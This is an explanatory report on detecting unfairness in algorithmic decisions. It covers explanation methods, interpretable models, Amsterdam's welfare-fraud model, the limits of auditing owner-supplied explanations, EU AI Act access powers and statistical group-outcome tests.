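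*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), a November study of parole decisions, reports a more positive result. Its "fairness explanations" are visual displays that alert people to a model's potential ethnic bias while they are making a decision. Its main finding is that these displays made decisions fairer. This doesn't contradict the other experiments, because the displays are more like the disclosures in the loan study than like SHAP or LIME. Schoeffer and colleagues had suggested a similar approach, showing decision-makers directly how fair the system is to different groups.

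A bank can disclose only what it already knows. It must compare approval rates for men and women before it can tell loan officers that a model approves too few women, and it must measure how closely a university is linked to gender before it can warn them about that university. A bank that has done both could also fix the model, though this may be difficult if it bought the model from another company.

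### Would trained auditors do better?

None of these experiments tested trained auditors. The loan, biography and rental studies recruited members of the public online, and the clinicians were experts in diagnosis, not in examining models for bias. The results are most relevant to people like the participants, such as a rejected applicant reading a letter or a doctor glancing at a heatmap.

An auditor would have several advantages over the participants, who made at most 20 decisions each, one at a time, and in the university groups didn't know the applicants' genders. Even if they had known, nobody could have reliably detected a disparity from ten loans, because the model approved only one more man than woman. An auditor could examine thousands of decisions, compare explanations between groups and check each input for a link to a protected attribute.

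Auditors would also know about proxies in advance. The loan participants made better use of explanations once they had been told that attending a women's college indicates an applicant's gender. This is a modest reason to expect explanations to be more useful to auditors than to the public, but the participants were deciding individual loans, not judging whether a model was fair.

Real proxies may also be harder to recognise than the one in the loan experiment. The researchers invented a single strong proxy and checked that every other visible input was at most weakly linked to gender. The proxy's meaning was also public knowledge. One participant remembered that Bryn Mawr was a women's college, though only after reading about possible discrimination. A real credit model may combine dozens of weak proxies, none of which would look suspicious in a chart.

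The experiments also show little about how often readers would wrongly judge a fair model to be unfair, because every model in the loan experiment favoured men and both models in the biography experiment made the same stereotyped mistakes. A useful test of auditors would include models that use gender or a proxy without producing an unjustified disparity, since highlighted words would probably lead people to misjudge them.

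## Are models that are interpretable by design better at exposing unfairness?

Models that are interpretable by design are better at exposing some kinds of unfairness, mainly the direct use of a protected attribute and strange effects of a single input, because readers can see the calculation the model actually performs. But readers can't tell from that calculation which groups live in a postcode or have short employment histories, so proxies stay hidden without further data. When Amsterdam built a readable model to screen welfare applications, the city and journalists found its biases by comparing outcomes between groups.

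### What the main designs show

A scoring system adds up a few whole-number points, like the credit scorecard described earlier. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, reproduces one that an algorithm built to predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested within three years. It adds a point for at least two prior arrests, another for a longer record, one for an arrest under a local ordinance, and one for being 18 to 24 at release. It subtracts a point for being 40 or over. The risks printed on the card follow a simple formula:

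risk = 1 / (1 + e^−(score − 1))

A 22-year-old with two prior arrests, one of them under a local ordinance, scores 3 and has a predicted risk of 88.1%. A 45-year-old with the same record scores 1 and has a predicted risk of 50%. A reader can see that age accounts for the whole difference.

A rule list is a series of if-then statements. Rudin's example predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everybody else. The model therefore predicts arrest for a 19-year-old man with no prior offences but not for a woman of the same age and record, so readers can see from the rules alone, without SHAP, that it uses sex.

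The algorithm behind this list searches for the rules that minimise:

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if it reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point.

Generalised additive models, which add up a separate curve for each input, can use more inputs:

log-odds = β₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here β₀ is a starting value, fᵢ is the curve for input i, and fᵢⱼ is a chart for a selected pair of inputs. The basic version leaves out the pairs. Suppose an applicant's score starts at 0.5 and loses 0.8 for income, 0.3 for debt, and another 0.1 for that combination of the two. The total is −0.7, which corresponds to a 33% chance of repaying.

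The explainable boosting machine is an additive model from Microsoft Research that learns from the data a curve for each input and joint effects for some pairs of inputs. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) emphasises that its explanations of individual predictions are exact, because they are the terms the model adds up. A joint effect of two inputs, which a post-hoc plot can hide, either has its own chart or isn't in the model. However, the reader may still have to study dozens of charts.

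A monotonic constraint restricts the direction of an effect. For example, a lender could require that a higher income never lowers a score, regardless of patterns in the training data. This protects applicants from arbitrary reversals, but the rest of the model may remain unreadable, and a monotonic rule can still exclude one group more than another. The two-year employment rule in the earlier two-town example never penalises longer employment, yet in one town it approves women at 70% of men's rate.

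### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin argues that organisations should use models that are interpretable by design for serious decisions, instead of trying to explain black boxes (models that are secret or too complicated to understand). An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong in one case in ten, and the reader doesn't know which cases those are.

Explanations can also wrongly suggest that a model uses race. A surrogate, like Jain and colleagues' imitation of Compas, may use race as a substitute for correlated inputs, such as age and criminal history, even if the original model doesn't use race. Rudin thinks this happened when the news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race to Compas scores and concluded that Compas itself depended on race.

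Part of the argument for interpretable models concerns mistakes by the people who use them. Compas uses more than 130 answers. If staff mistype 1% of them, about 73% of forms contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). Compas also leaves out how serious the current charge is. A judge who doesn't know this can't allow for it, whereas the omission would be obvious on a five-line scorecard.

Rudin calls it a myth that black boxes are much more accurate on data with meaningful columns, such as age or number of arrests. A large gain in accuracy might have justified tolerating the problems above. The short rule list above has similar error rates to Compas on data from Broward County, Florida. In a 2018 credit-scoring contest, the organisers asked for a black box with an explanation, but an additive model won a prize. Interpretable entries predicted default as well as the black boxes did.

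The most thorough evidence on recidivism comes from *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2020), which Rudin co-wrote. The researchers used data from Broward County and Kentucky to predict six types of crime over both six months and two years. Black boxes did not perform significantly better than interpretable models on any of the twelve resulting problems. Several interpretable models also beat both Compas and the Public Safety Assessment, a published scoring table that several US states use. The models did worse outside the region where they were trained, so none of them would be safe for a different state to adopt.

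Rudin also suggests why accurate simple models might be common. Many different models often fit a limited dataset about equally well, and if there are enough of them, at least one is probably simple. The argument is plausible, but it doesn't guarantee that an accurate simple model exists for a particular lender, or that anyone can find it.

Rudin concedes several obstacles. Companies earn money from secret models, finding the best scorecard is a hard computational problem, and many organisations lack the staff to do it. For images, it isn't clear what a readable model would look like, although some networks that compare parts of a picture with stored examples have been about as accurate as ordinary ones. On cost, she argues that an analyst's time costs less than a flawed decision about someone's liberty. She proposes that organisations selling a black box should at least have to report how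 accurate the interpretable alternatives are.

Wang and colleagues point out that existing techniques for enforcing fairness usually transform the model in ways that make it uninterpretable. Rudin argues that bias can be much easier to detect in an interpretable model, but she doesn't report an experiment that measures this.

### How much accuracy do readable models lose?

*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) is a continuously updated comparison of models for tabular data. It uses 51 datasets, selected from 1,053, that represent realistic prediction tasks. Models are ranked by Elo rating, as in chess, and a model with a 400-point lead over another is expected to beat it on 91% of datasets.

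*TabAbax* (2026) reproduces the ratings from October 2026. The last column below uses a measure called improvability, which *TabPFN-3* (2026) defines for each dataset as:

(model's error − best model's error) / model's error × 100%

| Model | Elo rating | Expected wins against the explainable boosting machine | Average improvability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | 1,957 | 98% | 4.4% |
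| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1,411 | 71% | 17.1% |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 1,359 | 65% | 17.8% |
| Explainable boosting machine | 1,254 | – | 20.6% |
| Linear model | 988 | 18% | 33.8% |

Boosted trees usually beat the explainable boosting machine, but not by much. On the 38 datasets for predicting a category, such as whether a borrower repays, the average improvability (lower is better) is about 22% for the explainable boosting machine and 20% for XGBoost. The difference is larger on the 13 datasets for predicting a quantity, where the averages are 16% and 11%.

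The newest competitors are foundation models, which developers pretrain on many other tables. They are now more accurate than both boosted trees and readable models. Rudin's claim still roughly holds for the black boxes she had in mind, but a lender who insists on a readable model in 2026 may be giving up more accuracy than in 2018, and one who insists on boosted trees may be giving up nearly as much.

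These are averages, and the loss varies widely between datasets. *XNNTab* (2025) compares models on seven datasets using macro F1, a score between 0 and 1 that gives rare and common outcomes equal weight. Logistic regression scored 0.015 below XGBoost on one dataset and 0.616 below it on another. Single decision trees scored between 0.015 and 0.190 below XGBoost.

Choosing the right readable model in advance is also difficult. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. Explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, did best at predicting quantities. No method consistently did best for yes-or-no outcomes, and a dataset's characteristics gave little indication of which would. They regard Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the performance-interpretability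 trade-off*, as strong evidence against a general trade-off, though that comparison concentrated on additive models.

Researchers are also trying to make the stronger models interpretable. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes GAMformer, a foundation model that produces the curves of an additive model in a single pass. *XNNTab* introduces a neural network that its developers consider fully interpretable and that scored within about 0.02 of XGBoost on six of the seven datasets.

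A lender can train an interpretable model and a black box on its own records and compare them. If the interpretable model is nearly as accurate, there is little reason to use the black box. If it is noticeably less accurate, its extra mistakes also matter for fairness, because they may fall mostly on one group.

### What reading the weights reveals, and what it doesn't

The lender from the earlier example already has a readable model: score = 0.5 + 0.3I − 0.2Z, where I is high income and Z is a postcode with mostly group B residents. If the lender objects to the postcode term, it could replace the term with its average value, −0.1, for everyone. The score becomes 0.4 + 0.3I. With the same cut-off of 0.5, the lender now approves the high-income half of each group, and the disparity disappears. The lender can make this change directly because the model is additive, whereas changing a bar in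 a SHAP chart does not change the model it describes.

Editing the postcode term leaves the model's other terms unchanged, whereas deleting the postcode and retraining can shift weight to other proxies, as in Papanikou and colleagues' experiments.

Even an edit can go wrong if inputs are correlated. Suppose the lender also records whether an applicant lives far from a branch, W, and that this is true of everyone in the postcode and nobody else. Because W and Z are always equal, these three models give every applicant the same score:

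| Weight on postcode (Z) | Weight on branch distance (W) | What a reader might conclude |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0 | The postcode lowers scores |
| −0.1 | −0.1 | Each has a modest effect |
| +0.1 | −0.3 | The postcode raises scores |

The weights are exact in every row, but the last row would mislead a reader about how people in that postcode fare. Removing its postcode term would eliminate the +0.1 but leave the −0.3, widening the gap between the two groups' average scores from 0.12 to 0.18. Real inputs are rarely identical, but strongly correlated ones can share or swap weight in much the same way, including when the lender retrains the model.

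The weight also doesn't show whom it affects. On the scorecard for released prisoners, the point for a local-ordinance arrest may fall mostly on one ethnic group if police enforce those ordinances more in some neighbourhoods. In Goyal and colleagues' loan experiment, even perfectly faithful charts didn't help participants notice bias that worked through women's colleges.

Even a model with a single input can have a hidden racial disparity. Wang and colleagues cite follow-up work on Compas in which a model that used only age produced a gap in false positives and false negatives between Black and White defendants similar to the one ProPublica reported. It would be hard to design a more readable model, but finding the gap would still require data on the defendants' race and whether they reoffended.

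Wang and colleagues also checked whether scores were calibrated, meaning that people with the same score reoffend at the same rate regardless of group. In Kentucky, a RiskSLIM scorecard and an explainable boosting machine were approximately calibrated for Black and White people and for men and women. The Public Safety Assessment's score for new criminal activity was not calibrated at its higher values. That tool is a table that fits on one page, and the researchers found the problem by comparing its scores with what people later did.

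### When simplifying a model creates a disadvantage

Readable models are often short, and leaving out information can itself be unfair. In *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) analyse a decision-maker who ranks applicants and accepts the best. They assume that an applicant's true quality depends on the inputs and not on group membership, but that fewer members of a disadvantaged group D have the inputs that go with high quality. They define a simple model as one that sorts applicants into cells using only a few inputs and gives each applicant the average quality of their cell. Short decision trees and models that drop an input both fit this definition.

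Their example is a college that stops reading admissions essays. To put numbers on it, suppose groups A and D each have 100 applicants with identical grades. Sixty applicants in A have strong essays, compared with 30 in D, where schools have less money. Applicants with strong essays have a true quality of 90, and the others have 50. The college admits 30 applicants.

| How the college chooses | Average true quality of those admitted | Share from D |
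|---|---|---|
| Ignores the essay | 68 | 50% |
| Ignores the essay but uses group | 74 | 0% |
| Uses the essay | 90 | 33% |
| Uses the essay and takes D's strong writers first | 90 | 100% |

Without essays, the 30 strong writers in D cannot show their ability, so the model rates them at the average of 68 instead of their true value of 90. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that a decision-maker can improve any simple model of this kind by separating out such people, or members of A who are worse than their cell's average. The resulting model is at least as good on both quality and D's share however many people the college admits, and better on both for some admission numbers.

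Their other main result is that ignoring the essays gives a college an incentive to use group membership. A college that reads the essays learns nothing more from an applicant's group, but one that doesn't can use group to help predict quality, because average quality is 74 in A and 62 in D. If it cares only about quality, it has a reason to mark down everyone in D. If the law forbids it to use group, it has a similar reason to look for a proxy.

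Kleinberg and Mullainathan connect this to a field experiment by the economists Agan and Starr, which found that racial differences in callbacks increased after some places stopped employers from asking about criminal records. One interpretation is that employers used race to guess whether applicants had a record.

This is a weaker argument for black boxes than the paper's title suggests. In the table, bringing back the essay raises quality but cuts D's share from 50% to 33%. The rule that improves both has to favour members of D explicitly, which discrimination law may not allow. The researchers defend including such rules partly because colleges may lawfully consider some disadvantages, such as coming from a poor area. Their proof also doesn't directly cover an additive model that keeps every input, since such a model doesn't replace people's differences with a cell average. The argument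 is still a good reason to check what a short scorecard leaves out and who would have benefited from it.

### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to decide which welfare applications to investigate. Caseworkers made that choice at the time, and more than half of the investigations found no wrongdoing. Investigators can demand bank records and visit people's homes, so a wrongful flag is a burden on the applicant. The city wanted fewer investigations, a higher success rate and no bias against vulnerable groups.

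Amsterdam chose an explainable boosting machine with 15 inputs, including an applicant's assets, previous benefit claims and number of registered addresses. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which republishes an MIT Technology Review article, the city deliberately left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. A council of benefit recipients and advocates had pushed the city to use fewer inputs and remove age. The council still opposed the project, and told the city in March 2022 to stop.

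The training data came from about 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the technical account of a joint investigation with MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, points out that investigators judged subjectively which cases were "investigation worthy". It also points out that more than half of the training cases had that label, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the people they normally dealt with.

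The city tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators re-examined the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The journalists later obtained results for each group:

| Original model | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those who merited no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
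| Wrongly flagged, among those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The last row shows the opposite pattern from the other rows. The percentages imply that investigators considered about 60% of the non-Dutch applications worth investigating, compared with 47% of the Dutch ones, so a flag on a non-Dutch applicant was more often "correct". The table doesn't show whether this difference reflects real errors in the applications or harsher judgement by investigators.

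The city defined fairness by the measure in the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. By that measure, the model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Leaving nationality and gender out of the inputs had not prevented these disparities.

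To correct the bias, the city reweighted the training data. Among the cases that had merited investigation, it gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to those with non-Western ones, and it did the reverse among the cases that hadn't. The gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared. The city then ran a pilot on live applications, which lasted from June to August 2023 according to Lighthouse Reports.

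In the pilot, which covered nearly 1,600 applications, the bias reversed. The model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It also increased the number of investigations and was no better than caseworkers at choosing which applications to investigate. The city ended the pilot in November 2023, after spending an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

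| Stage | People more often wrongly flagged | Who found the bias, and how |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Women and Dutch nationals | The city compared caseworkers' wrongful flags between groups |
| Original model | Non-Dutch applicants, people with non-Western nationalities, men | The city compared results between groups, and the journalists confirmed them |
| Reweighted model | Full-time parents, by a wider margin than before | The journalists compared parents with others, which the city had not done |
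| Live pilot | Women and Dutch nationals | The city compared results between groups |

Outcome tests revealed every bias in the table. Neither account suggests that anyone found one by reading the model's curves, though neither reports a systematic attempt to do so. The model's openness still let the journalists build a hypothetical applicant and see how each characteristic changed the score, and it let critics argue about particular inputs.

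Being able to read the model didn't show why the reversal happened either. Lighthouse Reports thinks the model flagged too many people because the city had set the threshold too low for real applicants, but found the change in who was wrongly flagged harder to explain. Chance may have contributed. If the model had wrongly flagged 15% of 800 men and 18.3% of 800 women, the relative difference would also be 22%, and a gap at least that large would appear about 8% of the time even if the model treated them equally. The published accounts don't give the counts needed to calculate this properly.

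The journalists' evidence has limits too. Privacy law prevented them from seeing individual records, so the city ran their tests and gave them totals. The city also couldn't fully reproduce some of its own earlier results. The two accounts differ on whether caseworkers reviewed the same applications during the pilot, which affects how far anyone can compare the caseworkers with the model.

After the pilot, Amsterdam went back to relying on caseworkers, whose decisions had shown bias against women and Dutch nationals in the city's tests.

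## What can an outside auditor conclude from the owner's explanations?

An outside auditor can conclude very little about a model's fairness from reassuring explanations that its owner produced. Several explanations can be correct for the same decision, and the owner chooses which one to show. Even checking that the explanations match the model's decisions can take more cases than an auditor could collect. Access to the model solves much of this problem, but the AI Act gives that access to public authorities, not to private auditors or campaigners.

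### Many explanations for one decision

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two situations. When a bank's developers look for faults in their own model, everyone involved wants the most informative explanation. When the bank refuses someone a loan, the applicant may use the explanation to challenge the refusal, so the bank has an incentive to give one that is hard to contest.

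Bordt and colleagues argue that requiring a model's owner to tell the truth would not overcome the owner's conflict of interest, because a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision. If income and postcode both affected a score, for example, there is no mathematically unique way to divide the effect between them. An auditor can reject an explanation that has nothing to do with the model, but can't prove that one of two reasonable explanations is more correct.

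The owner chooses the model, the explanation method and its settings, and often the reference data that the method compares each person with. Bordt and colleagues show that each of these choices can affect the explanation. For a common type of model trained on German credit records, they found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person. On a diabetes dataset, two models agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP values could differ considerably even when they made the same prediction for a patient.

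The earlier lending example shows the effect of the reference data. The model computes 0.5 + 0.3I − 0.2Z. A rejected applicant has a low income (I = 0) and lives in postcode Z. The commentary on Regulation B suggests comparing this applicant with either all applicants or those who only just passed. With a cut-off of 0.5, those who only just passed have low incomes and live in other postcodes.

| Reference group | SHAP value for income | SHAP value for postcode |
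|---|---|---|
| All applicants | −0.15 | −0.10 |
| Applicants who only just passed | 0 | −0.20 |

Both rows are correct, but income is the main reason in the first and postcode is the only reason in the second. An auditor who received only the first row would have less cause to investigate the postcode.

A reassuring explanation is weaker evidence when the owner can choose which explanation to show. Suppose each reasonable explanation has a 60% chance of drawing attention to a given proxy. If the owner can choose from five, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one doesn't draw attention to it is 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%. The results of real methods overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but the auditor doesn't know how many explanations the owner tried. An unfavourable explanation is more informative, because the owner had no reason to select it.

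Researchers have also shown that an owner can deliberately make a discriminatory model's LIME and SHAP explanations look innocuous, as *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) notes.

### How often methods disagree

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) compared six explanation methods on eight models. The methods were LIME, KernelSHAP and four that use gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in each input.

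One model was a neural network that predicted Compas risk scores from seven inputs. Ten of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated rankings of the inputs for several defendants, so inputs near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. The methods disagreed more about a model that classified news articles. Most pairs put fewer than 10% of their 11 most important words in the same position.

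Some methods agreed well, such as LIME and KernelSHAP, which had a rank correlation of 0.90 on photographs divided into large segments. But Krishna and colleagues found that methods tended to disagree more as models became more complex and had more inputs, which is also when an auditor most needs help.

Two explanation methods can disagree without either being faulty, since a gradient and a Shapley value measure different things. When they do, the owner's choice of method can determine what the auditor sees. One participant in the researchers' survey noticed that a method had given weight only to age and race, and took this as a possible sign of bias.

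Practitioners have no agreed way to settle these conflicts. Of the 25 data scientists the researchers interviewed, 21 had often encountered them. Of the 14 people who described in the survey how they dealt with disagreements at work, seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no method, and two suggested measures such as fidelity. The sample is small, but an auditor who asked why a bank had chosen SHAP might well hear only that its analysts preferred it.

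An auditor may not be able to tell from fidelity which explanation to trust, either. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* tested the effect of representing numerical inputs differently, for example by grouping ages into bands. LIME's attributions changed, but its local surrogates fitted the model about equally well. Agreement between methods doesn't prove that they are accurate, because developers can train a model to make its explanations agree more, as *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes.

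Even a single method can give different explanations for the same decision. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran SHAP twice on the same model and the same rejected loan applicant. In the first run, the main reasons were the amount of credit, existing credit lines and the length of the loan. In the second, they were savings, checking account status and credit history. This was a high-confidence prediction, so the problem isn't limited to borderline cases.

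The SHAP values vary between runs because the software estimates them from a random sample, in this case of 100 reference records. Exact values don't vary, but for many models they take too long to calculate. Hwang and colleagues recommend treating a single run as one draw from a range of possible explanations. An applicant who receives one chart can't tell whether the bank ran the software once or chose from several runs.

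### How many cases it takes to check an explanation

An auditor who distrusts the owner could try to check the explanations against the model's decisions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, calculated how much data this would take. In their setup, the auditor receives a random sample of people, along with the model's decision and the owner's explanation for each, but can't inspect the model or submit invented applicants.

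Each explanation has a simple rule and a region, which is the set of similar people the rule applies to. For example, a lender might say that, among applicants like this one, the model refuses everyone with debts above £5,000. To check this, the auditor finds other people in the region and measures how often the rule gets the model's decision wrong. An explanation fails if this error rate reaches a threshold γ, such as 10%. The auditor wants to estimate what share of the explanations fail.

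The amount of data needed depends mainly on locality, λ, which is the share of the population in the smallest region. If a region contains one person in 1,000, a sample of 10,000 will include about ten people from it. If it contains one in a million, the sample will probably include nobody except the person whose decision the owner explained. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give an auditing procedure that works with a number of cases of roughly this size, leaving out constants and logarithms:

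1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²)

Here ε₁ and ε₂ are the errors the auditor will tolerate in the threshold and in the final estimate. Making the smallest region ten times smaller makes the second term ten times larger. A proof also shows that no auditing method can do much better in every case. For any method, there is a model and a set of explanations for which it gives a wrong answer at least a third of the time if the sample is much smaller than 1/λ.

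An explanation's region can shrink very quickly as the number of inputs grows. In the paper's theoretical example, the data lie on three concentric spheres, and the model treats people on the middle sphere differently from everyone else. For a person on the outer sphere, any straight-line rule either is wrong for at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the population, where d is the number of inputs.

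| Inputs | Largest region for a reasonably accurate rule | Cases needed to expect ten people in it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 person in 81 | 810 |
| 10 | 1 in 19,683 | About 197,000 |
| 20 | 1 in 1.16 billion | About 11.6 billion |

The German credit records have 20 inputs, and the last number in the table is larger than the world's population. But the researchers designed the spheres to be difficult, and real credit data may be much easier. They accept that auditors can check some explanations for tabular data with few inputs, particularly those from methods that make each region as large as possible.

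The result doesn't cover SHAP, because SHAP values don't come with a region or a rule. An auditor can check that the values add up correctly, but both rows of the table for the rejected loan applicant would pass that test.

Passing the researchers' audit wouldn't show that a model is fair, either. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg describe passing as necessary but not sufficient for trusting the explanations. The refusal letters in the earlier example of two towns would pass easily, although one town had a large disparity between men and women.

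They conclude that groups of users, such as those a campaign organisation brings together, can never verify explanations in this way. Such a group might still learn a lot from the decisions. With a random sample of 5,000 men and 5,000 women, it could estimate the gap in approval rates to within about two percentage points, however many inputs the model has. A random sample would be difficult to get, since people with a grievance are more likely to come forward.

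### What would restore the auditor's position

Access to the deployed model helps most, because an auditor who can submit invented applications doesn't have to wait for real applicants whose data fall in a small region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg think greater access could overcome the problem, but they leave open what kind an auditor needs.

Bordt and colleagues argue that an auditor with this access should ignore the owner's explanations and test the model's decisions directly, using reference data of the auditor's choice. That is good advice for detecting a disparity, but they go too far in calling explanations useless at that point, because explanations that the auditor computes can still help trace the cause. *XAudit* (2022) also found in experiments that explanations substantially reduced the average number of queries an audit needed. But it left audits with incorrect explanations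 to future research, so its result gives little assurance to someone who has to rely on a hostile owner.

The auditor should also fix the explanation method, the reference data, the number of runs and what will count as a warning before seeing any results. This protects the owner too, since an auditor who wanted to find a scandal could otherwise pick the most incriminating explanation.

An auditor can use logged decisions to check whether the owner has supplied the model it actually used. Suppose a bank has logged 10,000 decisions, and the model it gives the auditor reproduces only 9,400 of them. The other 600 might come from an older version or from staff who overruled the model, and the bank should be able to say which. Without logs, the auditor might examine a fair model that the bank never used. Honest owners also need good records, as Amsterdam found when it couldn't fully reproduce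 some of its earlier results.

### Who has the legal power to look?

The AI Act gives most of these powers to market surveillance authorities, the national regulators that enforce it. Under the European Commission's *Article 74*, the authority for a bank's credit model is normally the country's financial supervisor. Data protection authorities or similarly independent bodies supervise systems for policing, migration and justice, and existing product regulators supervise AI systems in products such as medical devices.

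The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises two other groups of systems: those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as a large language model, and those within very large online platforms and search engines. The first group has exceptions, including many financial and law enforcement systems. The AI Office would therefore supervise a recruitment tool built by the developer of its underlying language model, but a national authority would usually supervise one built by another firm.

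| Who holds the power | Systems | Main powers |
|---|---|---|
| National market surveillance authorities (Article 74) | High-risk systems outside the AI Office's remit | See documentation and development data, and source code as a last resort |
| AI Office (Article 75a) | The two groups described above | Order access and explanations, make companies keep data, inspect premises, appoint outside auditors |
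| Equality bodies and other rights authorities (Article 77) | High-risk systems relevant to their work | Get information through the market surveillance authority and ask it to test a system |

National authorities can demand full access to providers' training, validation and testing data, as far as their work requires it. They can see source code only if they need it to assess compliance and other tests have failed or proved insufficient. This data may not show how a bank's model treats its current applicants. To find out, an authority would probably need its general investigative powers, which also cover deployers.

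The AI Office's powers are closer to what an auditor needs. Under the Omnibus, as published in the Official Journal of the European Union, it can order a company to provide access to a system and explanations of it. Access is more valuable because the explanations still come from the owner, even when the Office orders them. The Office can fine companies for incorrect or misleading information, but it could struggle to prove that a company misled it by choosing the most flattering of several valid explanations.

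Equality bodies are the authorities most likely to look for discrimination. Consumer and data protection bodies also have the powers in Article 77, according to the Austrian government page *Artificial Intelligence* (Digital Austria). If the documents don't settle whether someone's rights were violated, any of these bodies can ask the market surveillance authority to organise technical tests of a high-risk system. The authority must do so within a reasonable time and closely involve the body that asked (artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 77*). This is probably the Act's most useful power for detecting hidden unfairness, because it leads to tests of the system instead of more paperwork. However, the main duties on lending and hiring systems don't apply until December 2027.

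None of these articles gives a private auditor, journalist or consumer group a right to examine a model. These outsiders can try to persuade an authority to act, negotiate access with the owner, or work for the AI Office if it appoints them.

### Trade secrets and cost

Owners object to sharing a model because it can be valuable intellectual property. This is a reasonable objection to publishing the model, and even query access carries some risk, because someone who collects enough answers can train an imitation. The objection is weaker when only a regulator would see the model, because *Article 78* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires authorities to protect trade secrets and source code they obtain in their work.

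*Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) describes a similar compromise in the rules for general-purpose models, where sensitive information goes to a narrower audience under a duty of confidentiality. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) warns that companies can still obstruct the Act's transparency duties by claiming secrecy for a system's basic functions. A bank may have good reason to hide its model's exact weights, but it has a much weaker case for withholding its approval rates for men and women from a regulator.

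A more serious objection to checking explanations is the time and labour it can require. In Hwang and colleagues' experiments, computing SHAP values for 9,000 people took about 24 hours on one specialised processor, so the five runs needed to measure how much the results vary would take about five days. Exact methods for tree models are far quicker, but an authority may also need specialists to reconstruct old versions of a model and match them to the logs.

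The AI Office can recover all the costs of its supervision and enforcement from a non-compliant company. Even a company that complies must pay its own staff to answer questions and provide access. An auditor therefore has good reason to start by comparing logged decisions, which takes little computing, and to ask for explanations only if the comparison reveals a disparity or leaves a specific suspicion unresolved.

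## Which tests find unfairness that explanations miss?

Comparing decisions and errors between groups reveals disparities that explanations miss, whether the disparities come from a proxy, a combination of inputs or direct use of a protected attribute. The comparison requires knowing each person's group, and it can make an unfair model look fair if one group is small or the recorded outcomes are biased. Auditors who can query the model, read its code or retrain it can use other tests to overcome some of these limitations. Explanations are most useful after one of these tests has found a disparity, when they can help trace its cause.

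### Comparing decisions and errors

If one group is small, chance alone can produce a large gap in approval rates or hide one. Suppose a lender approves 300 of 500 applicants from group A (60%) and 18 of 40 from group B (45%). The ratio is 75%, below four-fifths. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is:

(p_A − p_B) ± 1.96 × √[p_A(1 − p_A)/n_A + p_B(1 − p_B)/n_B]

= 0.15 ± 1.96 × √(0.00048 + 0.00619) = 0.15 ± 0.16

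The interval runs from −1 to 31 percentage points, so these decisions are consistent with either no underlying disparity or a very large one. Almost all the uncertainty comes from group B. With ten times as many applicants from A and the same approval rates, the interval would still run from about −0.5 to 30.5 points. With ten times as many from B instead, it would run from 8.5 to 21.5. An auditor should collect more decisions about the smaller group, for example by covering a longer period, and shouldn't treat a statistically insignificant result for 40 people as evidence of fairness.

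Error rates are harder to estimate because they depend on even fewer people. If 20 of the 40 applicants from B would have repaid and the lender rejected six of them, the false negative rate is 30%, with an interval of roughly 10% to 50%. In practice, the lender wouldn't know that 20 would have repaid, because it never finds out whether rejected applicants would have.

### When the recorded outcome is biased

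Comparing errors can't reveal that a model predicts the wrong thing. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, found this problem in a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra help. The algorithm predicted health care costs as a proxy for illness, but health systems spent less on Black patients than on White patients because Black patients had less access to care.

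Suppose patients with four chronic illnesses cost $8,000 a year in group A and $6,000 in group B, and a model predicts both amounts correctly. If the cut-off for extra help is $7,000, only the patients in group A get it. SHAP would correctly divide each predicted cost among the patient's inputs, but nothing in its chart would indicate that cost was the wrong target.

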